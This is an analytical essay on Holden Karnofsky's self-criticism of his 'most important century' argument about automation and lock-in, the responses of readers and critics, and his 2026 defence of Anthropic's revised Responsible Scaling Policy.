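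He suggests that if all three are possible and this century determines which one happens, then this century has a good claim to be the most important for all intelligent life. If the three were equally likely today and the world ended up truly dynamic, he says, establishing that dynamism could still be the most important development of all time.

Karnofsky's thesis requires that this century decide which future on the list comes about. The same future can therefore support his thesis or count against it, depending on how it comes about.

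| Future | Supports the thesis if | Counts against it if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chosen lock-in | People make the choice this century and could have chosen differently | The choice comes many centuries later |
| Predictable competition | People this century could have prevented it | Competition would have won whatever they did |
| True dynamism | People this century stopped the other two | Lock-in was never feasible, or a later century could still bring it about |

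So the thesis can be wrong, but the list of futures isn't evidence that it is right. Karnofsky still has to show that lock-in is feasible, that it could come soon and that people can affect it. True dynamism is the hardest case to judge, because someone living in a changing world in 2150 might not be able to tell whether their grandparents had averted lock-in or had never been in danger of it.

Hanson's view could also count against Karnofsky's argument. If competition leads to the same result whatever anyone does, the long-run future may be predictable, but this century has no special influence over it. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that lock-in would be feasible, but leaves open whether evolution or moral reflection would push most civilisations to the same outcome.

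### How likely lock-in is

The lock-in post doesn't give a probability. In the interview, Dwarkesh Patel asked Karnofsky how likely lock-in would be if transformative AI arrives. He answered "a quarter, a third, a half, something like that" and added that he was "making up numbers". The bottom of that range matches the 25% he had given in writing for the galactic meaning of "most important century", so both figures probably reflect the same hunch. He meant only that lock-in was likely enough to affect the stakes.

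In Forethought's essay, MacAskill gives a different kind of estimate. He expects the variance in the value of the future, meaning how much possible futures differ in how good they are, to fall by about a third this century. He thinks most of the fall will come from things other than human extinction or AI taking control, such as one country becoming dominant or people dividing up the stars. This is a huge effect for one century, but it would leave about two-thirds of the variance to later centuries. Like Karnofsky's numbers, the estimate is a personal judgement, and MacAskill doesn't show a calculation for it.

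People could also know that the range of possible futures will narrow without knowing how to get a better one. MacAskill accepts that lasting effects matter for his argument only if people can predict whether they will be good or bad. His essay is much more convincing on how long effects could last than on whether they would be good, although he makes a reasonable case that a dictator's rule would be worse than most alternatives. Karnofsky told Patel that he was "pickier" than MacAskill about this. He wouldn't put money into most plans for improving the next million years, because he doesn't trust anyone to predict their effects. He makes an exception for misaligned AI, which he thinks could arrive soon enough for people to act on it with predictable results.

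## The two posts as self-criticism, and how readers responded

Karnofsky opens the automation post with the objection and then replies to it. In the lock-in post, he instead starts by admitting that he had argued the point thinly, then addresses five easier objections before the hardest one, competition between societies.

| | Automation post | Lock-in post |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the objection at full strength? | Mostly. Karnofsky puts it first and accepts nearly all of it | Partly. He gives competition its own section but answers it in three short points |
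| What he concedes | He needs extreme automation and hasn't shown how AI would achieve it | His case is thin, and competition may never end |
| What he defends | Automating a small set of activities could be enough | Technology could remove most other sources of change |
| What survives if the point fails | He doesn't say. Without much faster research, little of the argument is left | The claim about humanity, but not the one about the galaxy |
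| What would settle it | A detailed account of what AI can automate would help, but he sets no test | He invites further work, but sets no test |

Karnofsky reaffirms his thesis at the end of both posts. He expects further "poking" at bottlenecks to support his picture. He is "far from confident" about lock-in, but thinks most of the spirit of the series would survive without it. He doesn't give a probability for either weak point, so readers can't tell whether writing the posts changed his mind.

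In December 2021, eight weeks after the automation post, Karnofsky had a testable bet with the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz about the Omicron variant of Covid. Readers discussed the terms under Karnofsky (2021), in *Comments for shorter Cold Takes pieces*. Mowshowitz would win if at least three-quarters of US cases over the next 14 months came in the first two months. Karnofsky would win if they didn't, and the bet would be off if a new variant took over too soon.

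Nobody could write terms that neat for a claim about the next billion years, but bottlenecks are easier to write terms for. Karnofsky could have picked one activity from his small loop, such as making solar panels, and said how much of it AI would have to run by a certain date for him to stay confident.

### Two standards for self-criticism

In "Cargo Cult Science", his 1974 speech to Caltech graduates, the physicist Richard Feynman told them to report everything that might make their result wrong, including other explanations for it. The automation post does well by this standard. Karnofsky even questions a survey of experts that he had relied on. The lock-in post does less well, because he says little about why technology might fail to remove the first five sources of change.

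Open Philanthropy's own guide, "Reasoning Transparency", advises writers to tell readers which considerations matter most, how confident they are in each major claim and what kind of support they have for it. Karnofsky ranks the two weak points and is frank about his support, which was partly conversations in one case and a physicist's informal notes in the other. He falls short on confidence, which he expresses in words, not numbers.

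He was more exact in the comments under an earlier post in the series, on the burden of proof. A sceptical reader argued that the slowdown in economic growth was unprecedented. The world economy had doubled three times since 1965, yet its growth rate had fallen from about 6% a year to about 3%. Earlier in history, three doublings had generally brought faster growth. Karnofsky agreed this was important but thought he had already allowed for it. He said economic trends alone would lead him to put the chance of a growth explosion this century at perhaps 5-10%, and that evidence specific to AI raised it to a little over 50%.

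That reply is more useful than anything he writes about confidence in the two posts. It means most of his confidence comes from forecasts about AI. In the automation post, he concedes that the people making such forecasts may be imagining AI less powerful than his argument requires.

### A quiet reception

The posts drew little direct response. A copy of the lock-in post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many of Karnofsky's readers discuss his work, has a score of 44 and no comments. Karnofsky opened a Forum page for comments on his shorter pieces on 3 November 2021, six days after the automation post and too late for its first readers. Commenters there wrote at length about personal identity, utopias and whether hunter-gatherers were happy.

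One reader praised the hunter-gatherer piece for showing Karnofsky's thinking before he had become an expert. She asked how we can know that someone would change their mind if we rarely see them do it. Karnofsky agreed and wished there were more examples of people changing their minds. The two weak-point posts aren't good examples, since he ends each one believing roughly what he believed at the start.

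The best-known challenges came from outside the comment sections. Robin Hanson criticized what the series had said about lock-in, and Karnofsky responded in the lock-in post. Dwarkesh Patel later asked Karnofsky about bottlenecks in a Dwarkesh Podcast interview that includes a segment called "Lock-in & Weak Points".

A lack of comments doesn't mean readers agreed. One critic of the series, whose essay on the Forum has a score of 122 and 17 comments, thinks vague work often escapes criticism because critics first have to make its claims precise, which takes so much effort that most people don't bother. Others may then mistake the silence for approval. That may have happened with the lock-in post, but the post was also long and about a remote subject, and readers may have had nothing to add.

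### Criticism of the argument as a whole

This critic had read drafts of the series while on a research programme at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and was surprised by how readily clever colleagues accepted them. He objects that Karnofsky never gives a clear standard for comparing the importance of two centuries, so nobody can check whether this one is the most important. Readers can therefore agree with the vague claim even if they would reject each other's precise versions of it. He says little about bottlenecks or lock-in.

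The complaint is partly unfair, because Karnofsky does define two meanings of "most important century" and attach probabilities to them. But the critic also points to a 15-30% estimate elsewhere in the series, where Karnofsky doesn't say which meaning he has in mind. The figures in his appendix imply at least a one-in-three chance that this century is the most important for humanity. The gap is small, but readers can't tell which number he would defend.

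The critic also objects to how Karnofsky deals with the low starting odds. Karnofsky writes that if civilisation could last for billions of years, the chance that any given century is the most important is below one in 10 million. He replies that plenty of signs suggest this century is unusual, such as economic growth too fast to last. The critic answers that an unusual century isn't necessarily one in which transformative AI is likely, and that Karnofsky would have to show that fast growth, or whatever else is unusual, makes it more likely.

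Readers of the essay disagreed about how much evidence the claim needs. One calculated that raising its probability from one in 10 million to about one in five takes evidence that multiplies the odds by 2.5 million. Another suggested counting only the centuries of rapid economic growth, of which there have been about three. The starting probability is then roughly one in three, and the argument needs hardly any further evidence. The choice of which centuries to compare therefore matters more than almost anything else in the dispute. Karnofsky didn't list it among the argument's weak points, though he discussed it in his post on the burden of proof.

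Other readers defended the series, saying that it was a set of accessible blog posts and shouldn't be judged as academic philosophy. One accused the critic of misquoting Karnofsky. Karnofsky had said that he tries to examine strange possibilities "with as much rigor as possible", not that he had written the posts that way. The critic thought the paraphrase was fair.

A different essay on the Forum disputed what "important" should mean. One reader proposed dropping the word and restating Karnofsky's claim as one about a short, dangerous period after which humanity would be much safer. He doubted that Karnofsky and the essay's writer would still disagree, but he admitted that predicting trillions of years without new threats to humanity's survival takes a leap. Another reader thought Karnofsky had the better arguments but upvoted the essay because others had downvoted it without explaining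 why.

Karnofsky had already defended his wording under the burden-of-proof post. A reader told him that he tended to conflate the claim that transformative AI is coming this century with the claim that this century is the most important. The reader argued that a revolution as big as the industrial one could happen soon and be followed by several equally big ones. Karnofsky agreed that the claims were different and said he had tried to keep them apart. He had considered "extraordinarily important century", but felt it didn't convey how strong his claim was. He accepted that the title could turn out to be false.

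This is candid, but it supports the critic's case. Karnofsky knowingly chose a phrase that claims more than he needs.

### What a list of weak links can miss

The critic also borrows an argument from the economist Philip Trammell's blog post "But Have They Engaged with the Arguments?" Trammell imagines a conclusion that depends on a long series of loose inferences, each fairly plausible. Most people who work through it drop out, but at different steps. Believers then find that almost everyone who knows the reply to a given sceptic's objection thinks the sceptic is wrong, so they feel very secure, even though most people have rejected the conclusion.

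Karnofsky's argument has five links. Suppose that each one persuades 80% of the readers who reach it (the figures are this reference's own). Only about 33% of readers would then accept the conclusion. If Karnofsky wrote a post that raised one link's share to 90%, the total would rise only to about 37%.

This problem comes from the number of links, so an author who asks which link is weakest will miss it. That question also won't reveal a vague term used in all the links, or a poor choice of starting odds. Karnofsky comes closest to finding such faults when he removes lock-in and asks what is left, because that makes him look at the structure of the whole argument. He could have done the same with automation by asking what would follow if AI only doubled the pace of research.

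Trammell's argument has limits too. People may give up on a long but correct argument because they are bored or because the conclusion sounds odd. Their disagreement is more informative if they understood the step they rejected. Still, Karnofsky had heard every objection separately over years of conversations about AI, and Trammell thinks people in that position become too sure of themselves.

### Whether admitting weaknesses persuades

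The critic also suspects that candour helps the series win readers over, because Karnofsky keeps saying how "wild" and "wacky" his claims sound. The critic compares this to someone who begins, "What I'm about to say might sound crazy, but...", which makes the listener feel that it would be narrow-minded to reject the claim for sounding crazy.

Research on persuasion gives this worry some support. In 1999, the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe combined the results of many experiments that compared one-sided messages with messages that also raised opposing arguments. On average, people found a message slightly more persuasive than a one-sided one if it raised an objection and answered it, but slightly less persuasive if it left the objection unanswered. Some of the experiments used advertisements, so the results are only a rough guide to how people read long blog posts.

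Karnofsky answers the objection in both posts, which tends to persuade readers. But in the automation post he also leaves a serious gap, admitting that he hasn't shown how AI would get past experiments and regulators. A writer who only wanted to persuade would probably have left that out, so the admission is a reason to trust his honesty, though not evidence that the gap can be filled.

### Defending Anthropic's policy in 2026

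Karnofsky returned to public self-criticism in February 2026. He had helped METR develop the idea of a "responsible scaling policy" in 2023. Under such a policy, an AI company says which safeguards it needs before it builds or releases more dangerous models. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on its policy, and soon began pushing to change it. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) defends the revised policy.

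Many people had understood the old policy as a promise that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards fell behind, whatever its rivals did. But the policy allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of danger without equivalent ones, as long as Anthropic admitted the overall risk and pressed the US government to act. The new policy drops the implied promise to pause alone. Instead, Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its models and a "roadmap" of safety goals, which it can change.

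Karnofsky criticizes Anthropic's old policy, whose next set of safeguards would have required the company to protect its models from state-backed hackers, possibly within two years. He saw no plausible way to do that without something like a pause. He also felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models weren't dangerous enough to trigger those requirements, though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions.

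Karnofsky made some of the mistakes himself. He had imagined a clear point at which the risk would be high enough to justify a campaign for global action. But in May 2025, Anthropic added safeguards because it could no longer make a good case that its models posed a low risk of helping people build certain weapons. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

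He then answers nearly 20 questions, many of them hostile. One is "What is the point of making commitments if you can revise them anytime?" He replies that the revision took a year of effort, so "anytime" is hardly accurate. He wants revising a commitment to be somewhat difficult, though less difficult than it was for him, and he wants people to judge a change on its merits. Another question is what message the new policy will send to regulators. He says they might decide that companies' talk about safety means little, or that they can't leave safety to the companies. He thinks both are mostly true.

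These questions are tougher than any Karnofsky asks himself in the 2021 posts, but many commenters weren't satisfied. One of them, I.M.J. McInnis, observed that Karnofsky had answered the question about commitments by saying they were inconvenient to revise and should be easier to change. McInnis also objected that Karnofsky treats weak political support for a pause as fixed, when Anthropic's leaders could help build that support by calling for a pause.

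The commenter aysja thought the pressure to play down risks was a reason to doubt Anthropic's ability to govern itself. She wrote that Anthropic had relieved the pressure by removing the consequences of finding that a model was dangerous. Karnofsky replied that he meant the ordinary psychological pressure people feel when an answer would have unwelcome consequences, not pressure from executives. This doesn't really answer her point, because the pressure could distort a risk assessment wherever it came from.

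Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits Anthropic with announcing the change before it had to break the old policy, but believes the company broke promises that people had relied on. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Habryka does not include Karnofsky in this criticism, because he found him clear and consistent on the subject.

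Karnofsky is frustrated that people treat any loosening of a commitment as dishonourable. Mowshowitz's best argument is that their anger was the enforcement mechanism, since there would be no other penalty for breaking the policy. He now regards Anthropic's commitments as statements of intent, but promises to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for a long time despite significant harm to itself.

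The flaws Karnofsky admits in his 2021 argument give readers a reason to believe it less, whereas the flaws he admits in the old policy of Anthropic, his employer, give them a reason to support the new policy he is defending. The 2026 admissions that weaken his case are about the new policy. He says that nothing in its text forces the reports or the roadmap to be good, and that he would ideally like it to require outside review somewhat earlier than it does.

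Karnofsky also has more at stake in 2026 than he did in 2021. In another comment, he confirmed that his wife owns significant equity in Anthropic, and he didn't deny that this conflict of interest affects his views. He already had a stake in 2021, when he was helping to direct large grants based on the worldview he was defending. But readers could check most of that argument themselves, whereas in 2026 they have to rely on his account of much of what happened inside the company.

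Karnofsky says Anthropic might be right to pause alone in some future circumstances. He has described those circumstances in a private document, which he says he may adapt for publication.
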